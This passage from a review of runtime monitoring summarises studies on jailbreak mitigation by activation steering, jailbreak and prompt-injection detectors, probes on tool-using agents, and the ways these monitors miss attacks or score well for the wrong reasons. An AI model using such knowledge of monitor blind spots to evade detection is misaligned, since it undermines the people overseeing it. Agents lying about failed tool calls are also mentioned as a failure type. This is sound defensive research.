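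A correction of this kind can only choose among tokens to which the language model already assigns high probability, so it can't supply a fact the model never learned. On trivia questions, adding retrieved documents to the prompt produced exact answers 46.5% of the time, compared with 29.0% for PCNET's correction, but PCNET did better than retrieval on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions. Nielsen and colleagues tested no model with more than 8 billion parameters.

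### Restoring what a jailbreak switches off

*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues, February 2026) uses existing sparse auto-encoders to make jailbreaks less effective. Many jailbreaks wrap a harmful request in a longer text, such as instructions to play an immoral character. Aligned models usually refuse the plain request, so the paper's method, CC-Delta, looks for what the added text changes inside the model.

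CC-Delta compares the latent vectors for the words of a harmful request with and without the wrapping. For each of the 65,000 to 131,000 latent units, it tests statistically whether the wrapping shifts the unit's activity consistently across 2,020 pairs of prompts. It ranks the units that pass by the size of their shift relative to its variation and keeps the top ones, typically tens to hundreds. It then adds the average difference, multiplied by a chosen strength, back to these units so that the activations look more like those for the plain request.

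In Llama 3.1 8B, the wrapping made all 25 highest-ranked units less active, and 19 of them never fired in the wrapped prompts. Jailbreaks thus seem to work partly by switching off units that respond to the plain request. The units' labels did little to explain why. The top-ranked unit's label concerned legal limits on speech, but another unit seemed to respond to musicians.

Since the decoder of a sparse auto-encoder only computes a weighted sum plus a constant, the whole edit is the same as adding one fixed vector v to the activations:

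h′ = h + v.

Engineers can compute v in advance, which cuts the extra time per token on Llama from 2.2 milliseconds to less than 0.1. But the system then adds v for every prompt, harmful or not, instead of only after an alarm, so the drawbacks affect ordinary users too.

Assogba and colleagues measured safety as 100% minus the average harmfulness of the answers to 12 kinds of jailbreak, seven of which CC-Delta had not seen. They also tested instruction following, knowledge and fluency. The table shows the safest setting that lowered none of these three scores by more than 10 percentage points.

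| Model | Safety | Instruction following | Knowledge | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 53.9% → 63.3% | 65.7% → 56.4% | 56.8% → 55.8% | 100% → 100% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 56.2% → 70.5% | 81.1% → 71.9% | 72.3% → 69.6% | 100% → 99.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5% → 74.1% | 84.5% → 77.7% | 68.2% → 67.4% | 99.8% → 95.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 53.3% → 70.4% | 80.2% → 72.8% | 74.3% → 73.7% | 99.8% → 92.0% |

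The main side effect is worse instruction following, perhaps because a jailbreak is itself a set of instructions. With no limit on side effects, safety reached about 99% on all four models, but fluency fell to between 0% and 20%, so the models were safe largely because they no longer wrote readable text.

Steering with the difference between raw activations, without a sparse auto-encoder, worked about as well as CC-Delta on Gemma 2 9B (70.1%) but did not help on Llama at the same limit (67.4%). Adding a reminder to the prompt to behave responsibly raised safety on Llama to 77.3%, more than CC-Delta did, with almost no loss in other respects, but it was less effective than CC-Delta on the other three models.

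Refusal also compared well with CC-Delta. OpenAI's moderation filter, which checks prompts without changing the model, raised safety to between 79% and 84%, above CC-Delta in the table on every model. Assogba and colleagues assumed that the filter has no effect on ordinary performance, which is generous because it may block some harmless prompts. The filter did less well against PAIR, an attack in which a second language model rewrites the request up to 20 times in response to the target's answers. PAIR cut the safety of the undefended models to between 17% and 22%, and the filter raised it only to between 36% and 43%, even using the better result from checking prompts or checking answers. When losses of up to 25 points in ordinary performance were allowed, CC-Delta reached 63% to 68% on three models but only 34% on Gemma 2 9B.

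A monitor could apply the vector only to suspicious prompts, much as PCNET does with its corrections, and so spare ordinary users most of the vector's drawbacks. Assogba and colleagues did not try this. Selective use would make the defence depend on the monitor, so any attack the monitor missed would also go uncorrected.

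## How should a monitor be tested under distribution shift?

Most of the AUROC and FPR95 figures given above for image monitors come from the same kind of benchmark. Researchers take a classifier for one dataset, such as ImageNet, and treat held-out images from that dataset as normal and images from several other datasets, such as nature photographs, textures and handwritten digits, as abnormal. They then measure how well the alarm score separates the two groups. Images from different datasets may also differ in resolution or cropping, and a monitor can score well by responding to those differences. A variant that Ferreira and colleagues describe removes this shortcut by splitting a single dataset and training the network on only some of its classes.

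The benchmark takes little effort to run and makes methods easy to compare, but it doesn't show whether the monitored network was wrong. Ferreira and colleagues point out that testers can measure this by relabelling the same images so that "abnormal" means the network gave a wrong answer. Some errors also matter more than others. A car that mistakes a tree for a street lamp will probably drive on as before, but missing a pedestrian could be fatal.

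### When failures are rare

Benchmarks often contain thousands of out-of-distribution images, while a system in use may receive very few. Suppose 100 of a system's 100,000 inputs are out-of-distribution. Its monitor accepts 95% of normal inputs and misses 26% of abnormal ones, roughly matching SAID's results on ViT-B/16 under semantic shift. The monitor catches 74 of the abnormal inputs but also flags 5% of the 99,900 normal ones, producing 4,995 false alarms. Only about 1.5% of its 5,069 alarms are correct.

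On a test set with equal numbers of normal and abnormal inputs, 94% of the same monitor's alarms would be real. Its AUROC would be the same in both settings, because AUROC is based on comparing one abnormal input with one normal input and doesn't depend on how common each kind is. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) gives a similar example for tools that predict violence. Their AUROC stays at about 70%, but the share of "high-risk" flags that are correct falls from about 70% when 50% of people become violent to about 10% when 3% do.

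Whether it is good enough for 1.5% of alarms to be real depends on what happens after an alarm. If an alarm only starts an automatic check, the system has to check about 5% of its inputs, which may be acceptable. A person reviewing the alarms would see about 68 false ones for every real one. For half the alarms to be real, the monitor would have to catch the same 74 abnormal inputs while flagging only 74 normal ones, a false-alarm rate of 0.07%. Measuring such a low rate takes a lot of normal data, since 2,000 normal inputs would produce only one or two false alarms on average.

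### Thresholds chosen on the wrong data

AUROC needs no threshold, and FPR95 takes its threshold from the normal cases in the test. But a developer has to set the threshold in advance, usually without examples of failures, and the normal cases available then may differ from those the monitor receives in use. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this difference in *Beyond AUROC*, using four jailbreak detectors that read a language model's activations or gradients. They set each threshold to flag 5% of prompts from a curated set of instructions, then ran the detectors on harmless prompts from real users.

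One of the detectors, MTK, compares a new prompt with 1,600 stored benign and malicious prompts and tracks how its nearest neighbours change from layer to layer. It flagged 11.6% to 27.2% of the real users' prompts, depending on the language model. When Tehabsim and colleagues set the threshold on real prompts instead, the false-alarm rate returned to between 3.2% and 5.4%, but MTK then caught an average of only 57.0% of attacks on Llama 2, down from 96.5%.

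The detectors also missed some kinds of attack almost completely. For one kind, MTK had an AUROC of 91.8% on Llama 3 but caught only 0.2% of the attacks. On Llama 2, it caught 11.4% of them at a false-alarm rate of 5.4% and all of them at 7.6%, so whether it worked depended on a small change in the threshold. With a target of 1% false alarms, no detector caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average. Similarly, in *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by AI agents, a detector of false statements had an AUROC of 97.9% but caught 56.8% of cases at a false-alarm rate of 2% and only 18.9% at 1%.

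Random choices in building a monitor can matter as much as the threshold. When Tehabsim and colleagues redrew only MTK's stored prompts, the share of one kind of attack that it caught on Mistral ranged from 0% to 100%. They also ran the whole procedure with 50 random seeds per language model. The seeds in the published software gave the best average AUROC on three models and the second best on the fourth, so results from a single seed may be too optimistic.

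### Changing one thing at a time

A foreign dataset usually differs from the training data in many ways at once, so a good score doesn't show what the monitor responded to. Testers can learn more by changing one property and keeping the rest fixed. For example, they can add fog at several strengths to the same images and record how often the network is wrong and how often the monitor raises an alarm at each strength. Ideally, alarms become more common as errors do. The input monitor that Dario and colleagues tested on runway images would do badly on this kind of test, because it rejected almost every image with even light noise.

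For semantic shift, testers can use new classes at different distances from the known ones and report each result separately. A single average can hide poor results on the closest classes, as it did for SAID.

Testers also need shifts that played no part in the monitor's design. If a developer picks a layer because it detects fog well, a further test on fog will overstate the monitor's performance. For language models, it is hard to find a kind of failure that is missing from a safety classifier's training data, because developers train these classifiers on huge datasets. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, solved this by training their own classifiers on data that left out seven kinds of failure, including jailbreaks, lies about failed tool calls and extreme flattery. They then used another language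 model to look for any examples of these failures left in the training data.

With the threshold set so that 1% of ordinary safe conversations raised an alarm, the classifier alone caught 39% of the unseen failures. Adding two out-of-distribution detectors, one of them based on the Mahalanobis distance, raised this to 45%, a larger gain than from using a classifier with 20 times as many parameters. The benchmark also includes safe conversations in Swahili, which show how often a monitor flags something merely because it is unfamiliar.

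### Eight detectors on a simulated lander

When a network controls a machine, its actions affect its next inputs, so a fault can build up over time. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, July 2026) presents a test for such systems. Its example is an agent that learned by trial and error (reinforcement learning) to land a simulated spacecraft. At each step, the agent receives eight numbers, such as position, speed and tilt, and fires one of three engines or none. The detectors learned from 30 normal runs. Mittag and colleagues then tested them on 20 runs for each of nine kinds of fault, introducing the fault a third of the way through each run.

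The table gives averages over the nine faults. The delay is the number of steps from the start of the fault to the first alarm, or 334 if the run had no alarm.

| Detector | What raises the score | AUROC | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transition model | The next state differs from what a model predicts for the chosen action | 87.4% | 272 |
| Time-series features | Recent steps have unusual averages, ranges or trends | 83.9% | 49 |
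| Density estimate | Few normal cases lie nearby | 73.0% | 163 |
| Ensemble | Several prediction models disagree | 72.0% | 132 |
| Auto-encoder | The reconstruction error is large | 70.5% | 130 |
| Mahalanobis distance | The case is far from the normal mean | 64.9% | 109 |
| Divergence | Similar movements drift apart quickly | 53.9% | 262 |
| Cumulative sum | Small deviations add up | 49.5% | 146 |

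The auto-encoder and the ensemble did moderately well overall, but neither was the best detector for any fault. Time-series features detected noisy, missing or shuffled sensor readings almost perfectly. The transition model was best at detecting changes in the physics, and the density estimate was best at detecting a stuck engine. Delayed sensor readings were hard for every detector to identify because each old reading looks normal by itself, and the best AUROC for this fault was 69.7%.

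The detector with the highest AUROC was also the slowest to raise an alarm. It did so only when a score exceeded the highest score on held-out normal data, which rarely happened. When every movement became larger than normal, it had an AUROC of 92.7% but took an average of 297 steps to raise an alarm. A detector using time-series features had an AUROC of 89.9% and took an average of 27 steps. However, a detector with many false alarms will also tend to have a short delay, because it is likely to raise one soon after a fault.

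Mittag and colleagues also varied the strength of this fault. The transition model's AUROC was 60.8% when each change in the spacecraft's state was 15% larger than normal, 82.6% when it was 60% larger and 92.7% when it was 120% larger. Testing only the strongest version would hide the detector's weakness on small faults.

One way to check for drift is to score normal runs as if a fault had started at the usual time. These runs contain no faults, so a detector unaffected by drift should get an AUROC of about 50%. The divergence detector got 81.2%, because its scores rise during any landing. Comparing each faulty step with the same step of a normal run controls for this rise, and it lowered the detector's average AUROC from 90.1% to the 53.9% in the table.

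These results come from one simulated task and one trained agent, and none of the detectors used the agent's activations. The labels mark when a fault was present, not whether the landing failed. Mittag and colleagues define FPR95 the other way round, as the share of normal steps flagged when the threshold catches 95% of abnormal ones. By that measure, the auto-encoder flagged 66.8% of normal steps.

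### Alarms that only measure time

Tests of robot monitors can give a good score to a detector that only tracks elapsed time, because a successful run usually ends when the robot completes its task, while a failed one continues until time runs out. If a successful run takes 16 steps and a failed one takes 48, a clock that raises an alarm at step 24 will identify both correctly without any information about the robot. In November 2026, *EgoOddball* measured how well such a clock can score.

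The best possible balanced accuracy for a clock is

½(1 + max_τ [F_S(τ) − F_F(τ)]),

where F_S(τ) and F_F(τ) are the shares of successful and failed runs that have ended by step τ. If 90% of successes and 10% of failures have ended by step 30, the clock can reach 90%. This limit was at least 76% in 21 of 25 published sets of robot runs. A controlled experiment on 816 new runs confirmed the cause. Changing only the rule for when a run ends raised the clock's balanced accuracy from 50.0% to 96.5%.

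*EgoOddball* also calibrated and scored the clock in the same way as FIPER, the monitor that combines unfamiliar observations with scattered plans. It then compared only runs that were still going a quarter of the way through the time limit, and counted only alarms up to that moment. A clock raises an alarm on either all of these runs or none of them, so its balanced accuracy is 50%.

| Task | Clock, whole runs | FIPER, whole runs | FIPER, first quarter |
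|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 72.6% | 66.1% | 54.7% |
| Stacking | 50.0% | 73.2% | 60.1% |
| PushT | 97.1% | 71.2% | 53.3% |
| Pretzel | 85.0% | 85.0% | 66.9% |
| PushChair | 100% | 96.9% | too few runs |

The clock matched or beat FIPER on four of the five tasks. FIPER's scores fell by 11 to 18 percentage points in the first quarter, and on PushT it was not clearly better than chance at any moment tested. Part of the fall is expected because some failures have not begun by then. FIPER did better on a measure that gives more credit for early alarms, and the clock was never significantly ahead on that measure.

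Another control is to choose a monitor's settings on different runs from those used to test it. FIPER's published settings were the ones that worked best on the test runs. Choosing them on half of these runs and testing on the other half lowered its time-weighted accuracy by 4 points on average, and by 15 on Pretzel. In a separate test on 1,248 runs, adding images to a monitor that already used the robot's state and actions raised AUROC by 0.35 percentage points, short of the 2-point target set in advance.

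### Does a detector still work under attack?

Detectors trained with labels may also fail when conditions change. In *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, Bhandari and Lingthep (2026) trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read activations, on agents that use software tools for tasks such as banking and travel. The probes predicted whether an agent's next tool call would be wrong. The training data came only from ordinary conditions. The tests used new tasks, both in ordinary conditions and under three kinds of attack, including prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in the data that the agent reads. The table compares the AUROC of the probes with that of the tool call's token entropy, which needs no training.

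| Model and detector | Ordinary | Prompt injection | Tool poisoning | System override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 9B, probe | 69.9% | 67.6% | 71.1% | 62.1% |
| GLM 9B, entropy | 71.8% | 72.3% | 73.3% | 71.1% |
| Qwen 7B, probe | 62.1% | 64.2% | 64.2% | 57.5% |
| Qwen 7B, entropy | 79.9% | 81.9% | 79.9% | 78.2% |
| Qwen 14B, probe | 69.5% | 70.2% | 73.1% | 43.1% |
| Qwen 14B, entropy | 73.6% | 76.3% | 75.9% | 75.8% |

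On Qwen 14B, the probe worked as well as before under two kinds of attack, but under the third it tended to rate wrong calls as safer than correct ones. Entropy was hardly affected. After correcting for the number of comparisons, Bhandari and Lingthep found significant differences only for this model and this attack. Their study therefore doesn't show that probes generally fail under attack, but it does show that a probe's success against one or two kinds of attack is weak evidence that it will work against another. More generally, scores on fixed datasets don't measure how well a monitor works against someone who optimises against it.

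A detector can also score well for the wrong reason. In *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) trained a probe on the activations of a model that operates websites from screenshots. The probe achieved an AUROC of 99.8% at distinguishing clean screenshots from ones with a malicious instruction in a banner. Without retraining the probe, they then replaced the malicious banner in each screenshot with a harmless one in the same place.

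| Banner | AUROC against clean screenshots | AUROC of the malicious banner against this one |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious instruction | 99.8% | – |
| Scrambled letters | 99.8% | 48.9% |
| Harmless instruction | 99.3% | 71.8% |
| Coloured rectangle without text | 69.1% | 99.0% |

The probe could not distinguish the malicious instruction from gibberish, so it was probably responding mostly to the presence of a banner with text. It was somewhat better at distinguishing the malicious instruction from harmless ones, which suggests that it may also have responded to some of the meaning, but there were only five harmless instructions.

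The probe reached only 70.5% on attacks hidden in a web page's text and 77.1% on those hidden in a tool's reply. A classifier that used four numbers, including how much longer the prompt was than its clean version, reached 100% because the attack always lengthened the prompt. A probe trained on these text attacks was no better than chance at detecting the banners, with an AUROC of 51.2%.

Li, Fan and Zhuang turn these checks into a protocol:

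- Train a classifier on a few simple numbers, such as length and position, with the same training and test cases. If it does as well as the detector, the test can't show that the detector recognises malicious content.
- Create harmless controls that match the attack as closely as possible in everything except meaning, and compare them with the attack directly.
- Calculate the uncertainty by resampling whole runs, because steps within a run are not independent.
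- Claim only that the detector separates clean cases from this kind of attack in this test, unless the controls support more.

They added the controls after seeing the 99.8% figure. They tested one model on 20 runs, so the uncertainty is large, with a range of 33% to 65% for the comparison with scrambled letters. They propose the protocol but say it still needs testing on other models.

### A test procedure

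A careful developer could combine these checks as follows.

1. Write down the operating conditions, the errors that matter, the number of false alarms that operators can handle and the longest acceptable delay.
2. Split the data by whole runs or recording sessions, and give the final test set to people who did not build the monitor. Hodge and colleagues call for independent testers for the network itself, and the same reasoning applies to its monitor.
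3. Set the threshold on normal cases from the setting where the system will run. Then fix it and measure the false-alarm rate on new normal cases, including unusual but harmless ones.
4. Label every test case twice, once for whether it is unfamiliar and once for whether the network is wrong.
5. Test each shift separately and at several strengths. Include new classes that resemble the known ones, and at least one kind of shift that nobody used during development.
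6. Run simple alternatives through the same test, such as the top probability, the input's length, a clock and random rejection of equally many cases.
7. Repeat the test with several random seeds. For each shift, report the errors caught, the correct answers rejected and the delay, then use a realistic failure rate to estimate how many alarms would be real.
8. Run the whole system through the same simulated scenarios with and without the monitor. Ferreira and colleagues cite a study in which simulation revealed safety violations that tests on stored data had missed.
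9. Once the system is in use, record its inputs and regularly label a sample, because the correct answers are rarely available at runtime and conditions change.
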